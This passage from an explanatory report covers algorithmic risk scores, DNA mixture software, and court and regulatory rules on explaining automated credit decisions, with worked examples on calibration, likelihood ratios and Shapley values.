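ProPublica and the program's developer, Northpointe, both described the data accurately but disagreed about whether the program was fair. ProPublica called it biased because of the first two rows. Northpointe replied that it was fair because a rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the third row shows.

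To see why the two kinds of fairness conflict, suppose a tool gives only two scores, 20% and 60%, and is calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 60% | 500 | 250 |
| of whom reoffend | 300 | 150 |
| People with a score of 20% | 500 | 750 |
| of whom reoffend | 100 | 150 |
| Share of the whole group who reoffend | 40% | 30% |
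| Of those who do not reoffend, share with the high score | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Of those who reoffend, share with the low score | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Nobody can remove the difference in the last two rows while keeping these two scores calibrated. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, h the high score, l the low score and s the share of people who get the high score. Calibration requires

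p = sh + (1 − s)l

so s = (p − l) / (h − l). The group with more reoffending must therefore have more people with the high score. The rate of false alarms among people who do not reoffend is s(1 − h) / (1 − p). A larger p raises s and lowers 1 − p, so this rate rises unless h is 100%. The rate of missed reoffenders is (1 − s)l / p, which falls as p rises unless l is zero. Both error rates can match only if everyone with the high score reoffends and nobody with the low score does, which is perfect prediction.

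In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this result for any number of scores. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends, and reoffenders have an average score of x while everyone else has an average of y. Calibration makes the group's average score, px + (1 − p)y, equal to p, so y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p). Groups with different values of p cannot have the same x and y unless x is 1 and y is 0.

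When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with more than two scores can sometimes be calibrated and still have equal error rates at one cut-off, but "high risk" will then mean a different chance of reoffending in each group. Suppose the tool labels 80% of reoffenders and 20% of other people in both groups as high risk. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend, 80% of the people labelled high risk in the first group will reoffend, but only 50% in the second.

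The mathematics does not determine which kind of fairness a court should prefer. It also relies on recorded outcomes, which in the Broward data were new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's offending, and no test on arrest data will reveal the error.

### Who can examine a risk score?

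No US federal law sets an accuracy standard for the risk tools state courts use, and state laws differ. California requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools at least every three years. Idaho's 2019 law opens the data behind pretrial tools to public inspection, lets defendants see every calculation in their own score, and bars developers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case. In the EU, the AI Act has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality since February 2025. The Act classes tools that police and prison authorities use to assess reoffending on broader evidence as high-risk, and the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

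A defendant needs the inputs, their sources and the weights to check whether the score was correct for them. To check whether it was calibrated, they also need outcomes for local people with similar scores. Loomis could see the inputs but not the weights, and no local study of those outcomes existed.

Without a model's weights, it is hard to prove that an input error mattered. New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form but could not show how much it had raised his score. But an applicant can use the invented loan formula to calculate exactly how much the missed payment mattered.

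Developers argue that secrecy protects their investment, and that defendants who know the weights could tailor their interview answers. Tailoring is a reasonable concern for some questions about attitudes, but knowing the weight of a criminal record doesn't help a defendant change it. The investment argument is weaker if a simple public formula works as well. Dressel and Farid (2018) predicted reoffending in the Broward data about as accurately as COMPAS did, using only age and number of previous convictions. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, already publishes its factors and weights.

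### What a DNA likelihood ratio means

Forensic laboratories typically read DNA at about 20 places where people differ. A sample from a door handle may mix DNA from several people, with too little from some of them to read completely. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele compare two explanations of such a sample:

LR = probability of the DNA results if the defendant contributed / probability of the same results if an unknown person contributed instead

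This is the likelihood ratio. If it is 10,000, the results are 10,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed. It does not mean that the chance of the defendant's innocence is one in 10,000, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The odds that the defendant contributed also depend on the other evidence:

odds after the DNA evidence = LR × odds before it

Suppose that, before the DNA test, any of 100,001 people were equally likely to have left the sample. The odds that the defendant left it are then 1 to 100,000. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Combined with strong other evidence, the same ratio could make it almost certain that the defendant left the sample. Leaving DNA on the door handle does not prove that the defendant committed the crime.

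### Testing the ratios with Cllr

A likelihood ratio is not a probability, so its calibration is tested differently from a credit score's. Laboratories mix DNA from known people, then run the program on both contributors and non-contributors. A ratio of 100 is calibrated if it appears 100 times as often among contributors as among non-contributors. If 500 of 10,000 contributors get a ratio near 100, about five of 10,000 non-contributors should. Counting cannot check a ratio of a billion, because finding even a few such results would take billions of non-contributors, so trust in ratios that large depends partly on trust in the model.

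Researchers often summarise the tests with the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for contributors + average of log₂(1 + LR) for non-contributors)

A program that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither explanation, has a Cllr of 1. A lower Cllr is better, and zero is perfect. The table applies the formula to four test comparisons.

| Person tested | LR | Penalty |
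|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 100 | 0.01 |
| Contributor | 3 | 0.42 |
| Non-contributor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Non-contributor | 3 | 2.00 |

The Cllr is 0.61. One strongly misleading result can outweigh several good ones. If the last ratio were 1,000 instead of 3, its penalty would be 9.97 and the Cllr would rise to 2.60, making the program worse than one that gave no information.

Researchers find the causes of a poor Cllr by recalibrating the test samples' likelihood ratios with isotonic regression and recalculating Cllr. The drop in Cllr measures miscalibration, and what remains measures how badly the program separates contributors from others. Because Cllr is an average over the test samples, a good result on clean mixtures of two people is little evidence of how well the program handles a trace left by four. NIST concluded in a 2021 draft review that too little data was public for outsiders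 to assess how reliable DNA mixture interpretation was.

### Two programs, one sample

In a US federal case that Thompson described in 2023, the programs STRmix and TrueAllele were used to analyse the same DNA evidence. Both results supported the explanation that the defendant had not contributed to it. The likelihood ratio in favour of that explanation was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the comparison population. Thompson traced the gap to differences in how the programs modelled the data, separated weak signals from noise and estimated each person's share of the mixture.

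Small differences in assumptions can produce large differences in the result because the programs multiply ratios from many places in the DNA. Suppose the defendant has a variant that the sample doesn't show. One program uses a 30% chance that the test would miss it, and another uses 3%. If nothing else differs, their ratios differ tenfold at that place, and the same disagreement at three places makes the results differ a thousandfold.

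In a 2016 New York murder case, two DNA programs gave different results. TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match with the defendant, Oral Hillary, but STRmix supported one. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not validated the program on its own work, and later acquitted Hillary. Both programs could still be calibrated on average, just as 12%, 20% and 9% could all be correct default rates for groups that include the same loan applicant. A court that hears only one likelihood ratio cannot tell how much it depends on the choice of program.

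### Access to the source code

Defence lawyers have asked for the source code of these programs, with mixed results.

| Case | Program | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Chubbs* (California, 2015) | TrueAllele | No access, because the defence had not shown that it needed the code |
| *Johnson* (federal court in New York, 2016) | FST, New York City's own program | Access under a protective order, which limits who may see the code |
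| *Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) | TrueAllele | Access under a protective order, before the trial judge rules on reliability |
| *Wakefield* (New York, 2022) | TrueAllele | Evidence admissible; withholding the code did not breach the right to confront witnesses |

Developers have a good argument that reading code is a poor way to measure accuracy. An expert could read all of TrueAllele's code, about 170,000 lines, without learning how often the program gives misleading ratios. Testing it on known mixtures measures this directly and reveals nothing to competitors.

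Tests may not reveal that a program departs from its developers' description. In the *Johnson* case, a defence expert found that FST dropped data from some calculations, a step missing from the published description. The laboratory defended its results, but the defence could not have raised the issue without the code. A protective order deals with most of the commercial risk of disclosing code, and STRmix's developers already let defence experts inspect theirs under a confidentiality agreement.

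In most cases the defence needs the laboratory's raw data, the program version, the settings, the assumed number of contributors and test results for similar mixtures before it needs the source code. With a working copy of the program, its expert could then vary the assumptions and see how much the likelihood ratio changes. Ordinary disclosure rules often cover the case data and settings, but an independent expert may need the developer's permission to run the program.

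### Proposed Rule 707

DNA results usually reach a US court through an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this rule does not clearly apply if a party offers AI output without an expert, for example through someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

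Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) gives the first version, which applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Meeting Agenda*, 2026). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, pointed out that lawyers now use audit trails from health records without an expert.

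In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, which it defined as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A party offering such output without expert testimony would have to:

- give the other side reasonable notice
- satisfy the same tests of reliability as for an expert
- ordinarily provide an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the output, although other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough in exceptional circumstances

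Under the draft note, judges would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, whether the opponent can get access to the system, and whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances. A system that nobody can explain would usually fail, unless an expert could show how its developers trained it and that its error rate was low.

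If the refused loan applicant sued, the lender could offer its log, as a record of an event, to prove what its software did on 3 December. If it offered the score to prove that the applicant had a 16.8% chance of default, the score would be equivalent to an expert's opinion. The draft rule would then let the applicant demand evidence that the score was reliable, and the lender would find it hard to keep the pilot out of the case.

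The redraft has no legal force. The committee did not publish it for comment, and its September report (U.S. Courts, 2026) listed Rule 707 only as under "continued consideration". An October symposium was to examine whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from a civil litigation lobby group. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the committee met on 15 October and began with a panel on deepfakes, which a separate draft rule covers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Even if they revive it, Rule 707 may be years away, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that it was more than three years from taking effect.

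Some commenters wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. Furman records that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bellin looks for a solution in the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of statements made outside court. The committee doubts that the rule applies, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program.

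Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because it would bind only federal courts, and the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly. The Law Gazette reports that Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, the official law reform body, concluded that it "serves no useful purpose".

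The Post Office began installing Horizon, a branch accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

Fujitsu kept detailed audit data on branch transactions, but the Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining them. Even the standard extracts could mislead. In 2012 Horizon reversed a £76 phone bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, after a connection failed. The ordinary records attributed the reversal to the subpostmaster, and only fuller data from Fujitsu showed that Horizon had generated it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst who investigated the case, warned in 2013 that people could misinterpret such data in court.

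In *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause, and had caused, false shortfalls. It found the original version "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions remotely that looked like the subpostmaster's own. For several years, the logs of staff with the most powerful access recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did, and a tamper-evident log would have preserved these faults without correcting them.

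The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

A subpostmaster needed the full audit data, Fujitsu's list of known errors and the logs of remote access. Prosecutors had a legal duty to disclose material that might undermine their case, but the Post Office repeatedly failed to do so. The presumption made this failure more damaging because, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut it.

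### Reforming the presumption

The presumption that computers are reliable still appears to be the law. The government's call for evidence opened in January 2025 and has closed, but by early December 2026 the government had published no decision on the presumption. Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), their Amendment 61 would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that the relevant hardware and software were reliable. The legal reform group JUSTICE supported the amendment in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister said in February that work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion". But in the March debate, also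 on Parallel Parliament, a supporter of reform complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computers reliable remained.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some presumption that computers work correctly. Courts handle large numbers of phone records, breath tests and bank statements that nobody disputes, and requiring an expert for each would delay trials without making them fairer. The old rule offered limited protection because a witness could certify that a computer was working without knowing about its faults. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust, and would probably have found someone to certify it.

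That argument supports a quick route for undisputed records, but it doesn't justify withholding the error logs when someone disputes a record. Nine lawyers and computing experts proposed a compromise in a paper announced in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The party relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known errors, security standards, audits and management of changes. It would not have to prove that the evidence was reliable unless those documents revealed a problem or were missing. For Horizon, Fujitsu's list of known errors would have been enough to require that proof.

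The compromise fits ordinary record-keeping systems better than risk scores or DNA software. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, argues that both the old rule and the presumption are out of date for software that outputs probabilities. Such a program can run as its developers intended, with an empty error log, and still give probabilities that are far too high. Disclosure would therefore have to include the program's test results from cases like the one in court.

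## What explanation is owed to the person affected?

A refused applicant can learn why without suing. EU law gives people a right to an explanation, usually on request, and US law requires a lender to state its main reasons or offer to. No EU or US rule expressly requires the lender to admit that its scores were too high.

### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about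 the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation", and scholars disagreed about whether the regulation gave people a right to one. Goodman and Flaxman predicted in 2016 that it would. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it did not, because it mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which has no binding force of its own. They read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, partly because its reference to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing suggests decisions not yet made. Selbst and Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

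On the narrow reading, the lender would only have to tell the applicant that it considers credit use, missed payments and time in a job. On the broad reading, it would also have to say that a missed payment had counted against this applicant. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) chose the broad reading in 2025. It had earlier ruled on who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another uses it.

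### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from a credit bureau. The bureau can argue that it only calculated a number and the lender made the decision, while the lender may not know how the bureau calculated the score. For example, after a German bank refused a person a loan, the person asked SCHUFA, a large credit bureau, about their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

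The CJEU ruled on the case in December 2023. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company using it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would owe no explanation and the bank would be unable to give one.

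The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. A lender that refuses everyone above the cut-off clearly relies on it enough, but one whose loan officers overturn a fifth of the refusals might not. The override field in the lender's log would be the best evidence of how much its staff rely on the score.

### Ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK could not afford it. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already disclosed.

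The agency lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found this insufficient. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the next court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: the data, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's explanation.

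There was reason to check the information CK had received. It indicated very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to a refusal.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives a person in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The company must describe, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The complexity of the system does not remove this duty. Much of the reasoning resembles Selbst and Powles's argument that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it.

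Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A formula can still be relevant under the judgment. The loan model's four numbers might help an applicant who is comfortable with logarithms, but the lender would also have to explain them in words.

The judges suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. The lender could therefore write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments. That sentence alone might not be enough, because it omits the applicant's credit use and time in the job, which the model also used. A careful lender would also list all the data the model used.

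A different part of Article 15 entitles the applicant to their personal data and any available information about its source. This part matters most if the missed payment was somebody else's. An explanation would reveal that the model counted one missed payment, and the applicant could then use the data to trace that payment to credit file 7731 and the bureau that holds it.

A company that wants to keep part of its explanation secret must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The procedure also covers other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert recommended. By contrast, the Wisconsin court in *Loomis* let the developer of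 COMPAS withhold its weights without showing them to anyone.

National courts have begun to apply the rulings. In May 2025 an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation, according to Rijo. A German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority began consulting on draft guidance about how specific an explanation must be and how far secrecy can limit it.

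### A wider right for borrowers

A lender might try to avoid the GDPR's rules by putting a loan officer between the score and the decision. If the officer really considers the case, software no longer decides alone, and the right that CK won may not apply.

Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive covers this situation. It has applied through each member state's own legislation since 20 November 2026, 13 days before the invented refusal. The credit assessment only has to *involve* automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses the application must say so without delay and disclose any automated processing. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

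Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the output of a high-risk system. Because of the postponed dates, it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on the article yet.

| Rule | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The organisation that makes the decision, which may be a credit bureau | The procedure and principles applied, the data used, and the significance and expected consequences |
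| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |

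Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will probably add little for borrowers. It matters more to someone like a job applicant whom a manager rejects after software has ranked the candidates. Neither the credit directive nor, in most cases, the GDPR would entitle that person to an explanation.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, in a decision summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and it closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were locked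 out. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions.

The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority CNIL, the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human intervened at all. Uber disputes this. It says, according to TechSpot, that it never permanently closed an account without human review, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short, and that only 126 European drivers lost access because of low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

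The two accounts of the permanent closures cannot both be right. A log that recorded each closure's reviewer at the time would largely settle the matter.

PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. The published summary does not split the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information, so it does not show how much was for failing to explain. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for not informing drivers properly, which suggests that most of the new fine is for the automated decisions.

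In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could let software decide alone even if a person could have made the same decision.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Unlike the GDPR, the rule applies whether a person or software made the decision.

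Regulation B expressly rejects "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a stated reason for refusal. A lender could give that reason to every applicant refused by credit scoring, and it would not help any of them find a mistake or improve their chances. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough.

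The commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose that, on average, people who only just passed use 65% of their credit, have 0.2 missed payments and have been in their job for two years. For all applicants, the averages are 30%, 0.1 and five years. The table shows how much each factor adds to the applicant's log-odds compared with each average.

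| Factor | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of credit used | −0.10 | +0.60 |
| Missed payments | +0.48 | +0.54 |
| Years in job | −0.20 | +0.10 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant did worse only on missed payments, so that would be the only reason listed. Compared with all applicants, credit use would be listed first and the missed payment second. Both lists are lawful, but the first would lead the applicant to check the credit file, while the second might lead them to pay down debt. For a more complex model, the effects in the table would be estimates and could be wrong.

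A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies because the lender used a credit file. The lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the file and dispute mistakes in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. These factors do not replace the reasons Regulation B requires.

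### What the CFPB withdrew

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 stated that a lender must give reasons even if its model is too complex to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender cannot simply choose the closest match from the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague, as would "purchasing history" if the model cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped.

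The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains in general terms that the bureau wants to issue guidance only where that guidance is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back its enforcement. The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes both circulars.

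The duties did not change, because the withdrawal left the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations as they were, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out (NCLC, 2025). According to the notice, the bureau's guidance often went beyond the law, but neither circular is among the examples given. Much of Circular 2023-03 quoted rules that remain in force. The ban on ticking the closest box comes from an appendix to Regulation B, and the official commentary requires the lender to give the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. Lenders and applicants did lose the worked examples about professions and shopping, and a sign that the bureau would enforce the rules in such cases. State attorneys general and applicants can still sue.

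The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2021 opinion that a credit bureau breaks the law if it matches records to people by name alone. Credit bureaus must still by law follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, but an applicant refused a loan after being confused with someone of the same name can no longer cite that opinion as the CFPB's current view.

The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The summary lists no change to adverse action notices.

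The loss of the effects test still matters to someone with a miscalibrated score. Suppose a lender's model overstated women's risk without using sex as an input. Under Regulation B, a woman could have argued before July that the lender had no good business reason for using inaccurate scores, but she would now have to show that it deliberately used a neutral factor as a proxy for sex. State fair lending laws, and the Fair Housing Act for home loans, may still allow claims based on effects.

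### California, Colorado and the United Kingdom

From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions will let people ask how software reached a significant decision about them. However, the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so many lenders may have to provide little beyond the federal notice. A 2024 Colorado law would have required disclosure of the principal reasons for an adverse AI decision, but legislators delayed it and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that also starts on 1 January 2027. The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Rijo explains that since 5 February 2026, UK law has generally allowed significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them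 comment, obtain human intervention and contest it.

### Letters to the refused applicant

The rules would produce noticeably different letters about the same refusal. Under the GDPR, the lender could answer a request like this:

> Our software refused your loan application without human involvement. It used three facts: you use 60% of your available credit, your credit file shows one missed payment in the past year, and you have held your job for four years. The first two raised your score and the third lowered it. Your score was 16.8%, and we refuse applications above 15%. With no missed payment, your score would have been 10.0% and we would have approved the loan. You can contest the decision, give us your views and ask for a person to review it.

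The Consumer Credit Directive requires a shorter letter at the time of the refusal:

> We have refused your application. We assessed your creditworthiness by automated processing, using a file from the credit bureau. You can ask us to explain the assessment, give us your views and ask us to review the decision.

If the applicant asked for the explanation, the lender could reuse most of the GDPR letter, but it would also have to describe the risks of the processing:

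> The assessment may be wrong if the credit file contains a mistake, or if our software inaccurately estimates the risk of people with your score.

An answer under Article 86 of the AI Act would concentrate on what the software contributed:

> Credit-scoring software gave you a score of 16.8%. We refuse every application that scores above 15%, and no member of staff considered yours, so the score determined the outcome. The main factors in your score were your use of credit and a missed payment.

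The core of a US notice could be very brief:

> We have refused your application. The main reasons are how much of your available credit you are using and a missed payment in the past year. We used a report from the credit bureau, but the bureau did not make this decision. You can get a free copy of the report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any mistakes in it.

The US letter gives the applicant the least information about how the model works, but it has the advantage that the applicant gets the reasons without having to know about a right of access. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

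### Must the lender mention the pilot?

All these letters could be accurate and complete without telling the applicant that only 12% of people with the same score had defaulted. Regulation B covers the factors in the score, not its accuracy. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can require a lender to disclose a score and the range of possible scores, but not the score's margin of error. Article 86 of the AI Act covers the system's role in the decision. The Act also requires the provider to give information about accuracy to the lender, but not to the applicant.

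The judgment in CK's case does not mention calibration either. Even the expert's long list would not have revealed whether the scores were calibrated, because a year of other people's scores can show that the agency applied its rule consistently, but not how many of those people paid their bills. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have mistakes corrected. The applicant could argue that 16.8% is a mistake, but the lender would reply that the model calculated it correctly and that a forecast about one person is neither true nor false.

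The Consumer Credit Directive offers the best argument for disclosure, since a lender that must explain the "risks involved" in its processing should arguably disclose that it has tested its scores and found them too high. But "risks" could also mean only general risks, like those in the letter above, and there is no case law to settle the question because the directive has applied for only two weeks.

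Other rules may at least stop the lender from misleading the applicant. If the lender wrote "you have a 16.8% chance of defaulting" after seeing the pilot, it might breach the GDPR's fairness requirement in Europe or the ban on deceptive practices in the United States. It could avoid the problem by calling the figure a score rather than a chance, as in the letters above.

Legislators could close the gap by requiring one more sentence: "In our last test, in 2026, about 12% of people with your score defaulted." An applicant who saw that figure beside a 15% cut-off would have an obvious ground for a complaint. Lenders could object that people might misunderstand the figure, and that a duty to publish bad results discourages testing. The second objection is serious, because a lender could avoid bad results by never testing. The duty would therefore also have to make lenders without results tell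 applicants that they had never tested the score.

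## Do explanation methods give the real reasons for a decision?

The letters to the refused applicant were easy to write because anyone can read the loan model. Lenders with less readable models depend on post-hoc explanations. The loan formula is a useful test of the methods that produce these explanations because anyone can check their results against the arithmetic.

### Shapley values for the refused loan

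SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, computes Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In a credit model, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison applicant's score.

Suppose the average person in the model's training data uses 30% of their credit, has 0.2 missed payments and has held their job for six years. The formula gives that person a log-odds of −2.88, or a probability of 5.3%. The method starts with these values, replaces them one at a time with the refused applicant's, and records how much each replacement changes the score. The change can depend on the order of the replacements, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order, of which there are six for three inputs.

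| Input | Average person | Refused applicant | Share of the log-odds | Share of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit used | 30% | 60% | +0.60 | +5.4 points |
| Missed payments | 0.2 | 1 | +0.48 | +4.3 points |
| Years in job | 6 | 4 | +0.20 | +1.8 points |
| Total | | | +1.28 | +11.5 points |

The log-odds is a simple sum, so the order makes no difference and each share is the weight times the gap (for credit use, 2.0 × 0.3). But replacing credit use first adds 4.0 points to the probability, while replacing it last adds 6.8. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to try, so software often estimates the values from a sample.

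The ranking depends on who the applicant is compared with, as it did for the reasons in the US notice. Compared with people who only just passed, credit use counts slightly in the applicant's favour, and the missed payment becomes the main reason.

Shapley values also cannot show that the score is too high. Correcting the model to match the pilot subtracts 0.4 from everyone's log-odds, including the comparison applicant's, so the gap between the two applicants stays at 1.28. The applicant would get the same list of log-odds shares whether they were refused with a score of 16.8% or approved with a score of 11.9%.

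### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation starts from the cut-off. A probability of 15% is a log-odds of about −1.735, so the applicant's −1.6 had to fall by 0.135. Any one of these differences would have been enough:

- using 53% of available credit instead of 60% (0.135 / 2.0 is about 0.07)
- 17 more months in the same job (0.135 / 0.1 is 1.35 years)
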